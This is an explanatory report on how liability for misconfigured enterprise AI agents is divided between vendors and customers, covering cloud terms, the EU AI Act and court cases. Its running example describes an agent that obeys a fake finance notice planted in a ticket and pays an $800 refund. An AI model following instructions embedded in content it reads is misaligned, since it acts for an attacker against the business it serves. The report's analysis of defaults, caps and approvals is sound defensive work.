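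An analyst at Gartner (2026) argues that blocking agents altogether can push employees toward tools the company hasn't approved, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement. Many companies wouldn't notice if this happened. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 respondents for AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, and found that 21.1% of organizations didn't know whether their employees were using unsanctioned agents. An employee who can't get the parking agent approved might build it with a personal account on another service, then connect it to the company mailbox because people send their parking questions by email. The shop's data policies, approval steps and logs wouldn't cover that agent.

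## Who is responsible when a customer's agent is unsafely configured?

If an online shop's badly configured agent pays a wrong refund, the vendor's terms of service usually make the shop bear the loss. The terms follow the shared responsibility model from cloud computing, in which the vendor secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it.

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

With online file storage, the vendor guards the data center and fixes flaws in the software, and the customer decides who may open which files. The vendor is therefore at fault if a burglar steals a disk, while the customer is at fault if an employee makes the payroll folder public.

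Responsibility for real failures isn't always easy to divide between provider and customer. In 2019, an intruder got past a firewall that the bank Capital One had misconfigured and took data on about 100 million Americans from its storage on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million. Two senators asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon too, arguing that AWS knew about this kind of attack and hadn't protected its customers against it. The month after the senators' request, AWS released a safer version of the feature the intruder had exploited, but customers had to choose to use it.

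Agents make responsibility harder to divide because the vendor and the customer both contribute to every action. Suppose the fake notice from the finance department leads to an $800 refund. The vendor supplied the orchestration, the default settings and usually the model that treated the notice as an instruction. The shop supplied the refund tool, the ticket and an account that could pay $800. A better model might not have followed the notice, and an account with narrower permissions would have blocked the payment.

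The vendor can also change its part when the customer has changed nothing. For example, if AWS changes the model in its managed defaults, an agent may respond differently to the same ticket next month.

Microsoft divides AI services into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that connects it to data and other systems, and how people use the application. For finished products such as Microsoft Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including its safety systems and plugin governance. Customers that build their own applications on Microsoft's models take on more of the work. Copilot Studio is hard to place because Microsoft runs the software but the customer's employee builds the agent. A refund tool added by that employee could count as a plugin for Microsoft to govern or as part of the customer's own application.

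SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, describes a clearer division of responsibility for Agent 365. Microsoft provides the monitoring, policy enforcement and audit records, while the customer configures them, decides what agents may do and is responsible for the outcomes. SoftwareOne finds this division reasonable but advises customers not to accept it as settled.

### What the vendors' terms say

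Google Cloud's terms are unusually explicit about agents. The July 2026 version makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for deciding whether the agent suits the job, for connecting it to data and systems, and for supervising it. Google also disclaims liability for outside services that an agent uses, which would include the shop's payment system.

AWS makes customers and their end users responsible for all actions taken through its AI services. It requires appropriate human oversight for "consequential decisions", such as those on hiring or lending. Refunds aren't among its examples, so the shop could probably leave out the approval step without breaking this rule. The terms are stricter for AgentCore Payments, a preview service that lets agents pay outside sellers from a digital wallet. Customers using it must have safeguards "such as human-in-the-loop" where the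 use case calls for them, and are solely responsible for any transaction or dispute.

AWS's general agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts "except to the extent caused by our breach". If the shop's rule forbade an $800 refund and the policy engine let it through, the shop might be able to argue that AWS had broken the agreement. It would have no such argument if somebody at the shop had typed the wrong limit.

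Both companies promise to defend customers against lawsuits over AI output, but only for intellectual property claims, such as copyright. Google adds that an agent's actions don't count as output. It might therefore defend the shop if an AI-written product description copied a competitor's, but not if the agent refunded the wrong order.

Previews come with even less protection. Google limits its liability for them to at most $25,000, with a few exceptions such as fraud, and tells customers not to use them for personal data. That advice would rule out a preview control that processes customers' tickets.

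Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* makes administrators responsible for the data an agent can reach, the design of its actions, and authentication. Salesforce supplies the platform's security, some conversation guardrails, and ready-made actions for identifying customers. Under this division, if a shop leaves the identity check out of its order lookup and a stranger learns a customer's address, the shop is responsible. Salesforce's acceptable use policy (2025) also leaves customers to determine whether their use of AI is safe.

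ServiceNow responded similarly to the agent discovery behavior that AppOmni reported. It said the default was intended and clarified its documentation, leaving customers to separate the agents themselves.

These terms bind only the vendor and the shop. They don't prevent a regulator from acting against either company, and someone who never agreed to them can still sue.

### Who is better placed to prevent the mistake?

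The main argument for holding the customer responsible is that only the customer knows which actions matter. A $5,000 refund is routine for a furniture company and alarming for a shop that sells phone cases. A vendor can't distinguish these cases by a tool's name, and neither company would want the vendor to decide who gets a refund. The customer also controls settings the vendor can't reach, such as the refund cap in the payment system. If vendors had to repay every wrong refund, customers would have less reason to set those caps, and vendors would probably raise their prices or forbid agents from handling money.

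This is convincing for the refund limit but much less so for credentials. Hardly any company wants strangers to act through its head of support's account, and a vendor can know that without knowing anything else about the customer.

The case for vendor responsibility starts with how predictable these mistakes are. Microsoft's list of ten misconfigurations shows that it knows how makers go wrong. When many customers make the same mistake, the product is probably part of the cause. Vendors also promote these tools to people with no security training. It is odd to tell an HR specialist that describing a process is enough to build an agent, then expect them to choose the agent's run-as identity.

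A vendor can also protect far more people with one change. For years, companies accidentally exposed private files by making their AWS storage public. In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access by default on new storage containers. Customers who want public files can still turn the block off, but it now protects those who would have forgotten to set it themselves.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners made this argument about software in general in 2023. Vendors often publish "hardening guides" that explain how customers can secure a product after buying it. The agencies wanted vendors to ship products already secure and publish "loosening guides" that explain the risks of relaxing each setting.

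Strict defaults have limits, though. If a platform asked for approval before every tool call, makers would soon look for the setting that turns the requests off, and some would leave them off even for refunds.

### A refund agent on its maker's account

Suppose the head of support builds the shop's website agent in Copilot Studio with maker credentials and no approval step, and publishes it in October 2026 despite Copilot Studio's warning about the credentials. A week later, a customer submits a ticket with the fake notice and receives $800.

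| Change | Who could have made it | What would have happened to the $800 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Block maker credentials by default | Microsoft | The agent couldn't have paid it from the maker's account |
| Block maker credentials in this environment | The shop's administrator | The same |
| Give the agent an account with a $500 cap | The shop | The payment system would have refused it |
| Ask the user before every refund by default | Microsoft | The customer would have confirmed it |
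| Ask a supervisor about refunds above $500 | The maker | A careful supervisor would have rejected it |

Microsoft could have prevented the credential mistake without knowing anything about the shop. If it had blocked maker credentials, the public agent couldn't have paid any refunds. That would have been inconvenient, but it would have forced the head of support to ask the IT department for a proper account, and somebody would have had to choose its cap. Microsoft couldn't have made them choose a sensible cap. If the IT department had set it at $5,000, the agent would still have paid the $800.

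The missing approval step is more clearly the shop's failure. A vendor can make the agent ask the user for confirmation, but here the user is the attacker. For the agent to ask a supervisor instead, someone has to decide who the supervisor is and which refunds are large enough to need approval.

The administrator's share of the responsibility depends on whether Microsoft's switch for forbidding maker credentials came out in August, as planned. If it did, the shop had more than a month to use it. Otherwise, an administrator who understood the risk would have had to block the payment connector altogether.

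It would be fair to give Microsoft much of the blame for the credentials and the shop the blame for the missing approval, but terms like Google's would leave the shop to bear the whole loss.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or put it into service under their own name, from deployers. VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". A business that builds an agent on a vendor's platform and offers it under its own name may be both a provider and a deployer.

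Most of the detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, manages workers or scores people's credit. The table applies these categories to some typical enterprise agents.

| Agent | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Refunds broken headphones | Not high-risk |
| Answers employees' questions about parking | Not high-risk |
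| Adds contractors to project folders | Probably not high-risk |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Assesses whether a consumer can have a loan | High-risk |
| Routes insurance claims | Unclear |

An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the classification depends on a system's purpose and actual use, so "it is just a chatbot" isn't a sufficient analysis. The article gives ranking applicants and routing insurance claims as examples. The insurance example is less certain, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims.

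According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a customer that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. For example, if an employee adds applicant ranking to a general HR agent, the customer may have to meet requirements that it expected its vendor to handle.

One of those requirements, Article 14, is that people can effectively oversee the system while it runs. They must be able to interrupt it and to disregard its output, and the design should help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Deployers have duties of their own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. They must:

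- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and authorities if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- inform workers before using the system in the workplace.

A recruiter who approves hundreds of rankings a day but has no authority to reject one wouldn't satisfy the oversight duty. The default log retention periods could also be too short. Purview's standard 180 days is slightly less than six months, and the standard period for Google's Data Access logs is much shorter.

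None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in regulated products. One reason for the postponement was delays to the technical standards, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

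Some broader duties already apply. The Act's transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt, and generally require that people be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system. Salesforce's acceptable use policy separately requires customers to disclose that they are using AI. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's knowledge of AI, according to the Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. A sensible first step would be to teach the head of support what maker credentials do.

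The Act doesn't require a supervisor to approve an $800 refund, and it won't in December 2027 either, because the refund agent isn't high-risk. Other EU laws cover some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, data protection law applies whatever its risk category. The shop is normally responsible for the leak because it decides how to use its customers' data.

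### US law and court decisions

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act, so regulators mostly rely on older laws. In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The FTC acted against Rite Aid as the user of the technology, even though outside vendors had supplied it.

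Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both vendors and customers. They can still dispute the cause of the harm or argue that someone else was at fault, so records showing that an agent's refund limit was tested could help a shop defend itself.

The best-known court case comes from Canada. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including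 interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. The case is still a useful warning, because the chatbot couldn't issue refunds at all. The shop could block every refund above $500 and still owe a customer $750 because its agent promised the money in an email.

Vendors can sometimes face legal claims over how customers use their software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software employers used to screen applications. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted on the employers' behalf, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. The ruling suggests that a vendor takes a greater legal risk when its product makes the decision than when it only supplies the tools, but the reasoning rests on employment law,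 and the judge did not find that Workday had discriminated.

All of these cases concern harm to people outside the company, but in the $800 refund example, the shop itself has lost the money. The shop can try to recover it from the dishonest customer, but a claim against the vendor would depend mainly on the vendor's contract with the shop.

### Ways to share the responsibility

Vendors could adopt strict defaults for new agents and give customers time to adapt existing ones. Microsoft did something similar in early 2025, when it extended full enforcement of data policies to all tenants in stages. It could likewise block maker credentials in every new environment and announce a date for blocking them in existing environments.

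A mandatory warning is easier to introduce because it breaks nothing. It is also the least effective option, since the head of support published the agent despite a warning. A warning may shift the blame to the customer without making the agent safer. It would work better if it also went to an administrator and stated the consequence, such as "Everyone who uses this agent will issue refunds from your account."

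With an administrator-only override, makers can choose a stricter setting but need an administrator's permission for a looser one. The head of support would then have had to explain to the IT department why a public agent needed a $5,000 account. The drawback is another queue of requests, which could also cause approval fatigue.

Salesforce already requires an agent to ask the user before a partner's packaged action changes data or sends email on the user's behalf. When customers build their own actions, the builder can leave this confirmation off. Salesforce could let administrators make it compulsory for those actions too.

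Insurance can spread a loss, though it doesn't determine who should have prevented it. In 2025, the startup Armilla began offering cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London, but payment depended on whether the system had performed worse than the insurer initially expected. A policy like that might not help the shop, because its agent was badly configured from the first day. An insurer could do more good by requiring a refund cap and an approval step before covering the agent.

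Customers can also negotiate who pays for losses. A reasonable contract would make the vendor pay when a control doesn't work as documented and the customer pay when it chose the wrong setting. Under those terms, Microsoft would have paid for losses caused by the missing log entries that Datadog found, and the shop would have paid for losses caused by its refund limit. The customer could also ask for notice before a default changes. A bank is more likely to get these terms than a small shop.

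Even a well-negotiated contract may not cover features added later. Under Salesforce's *Product Terms Directory*, the terms in force at the start of an order apply for its duration, but new functions can bring new terms. Before a maker turns on a new kind of agent mid-contract, someone should check how any new terms apply to the agent's actions.
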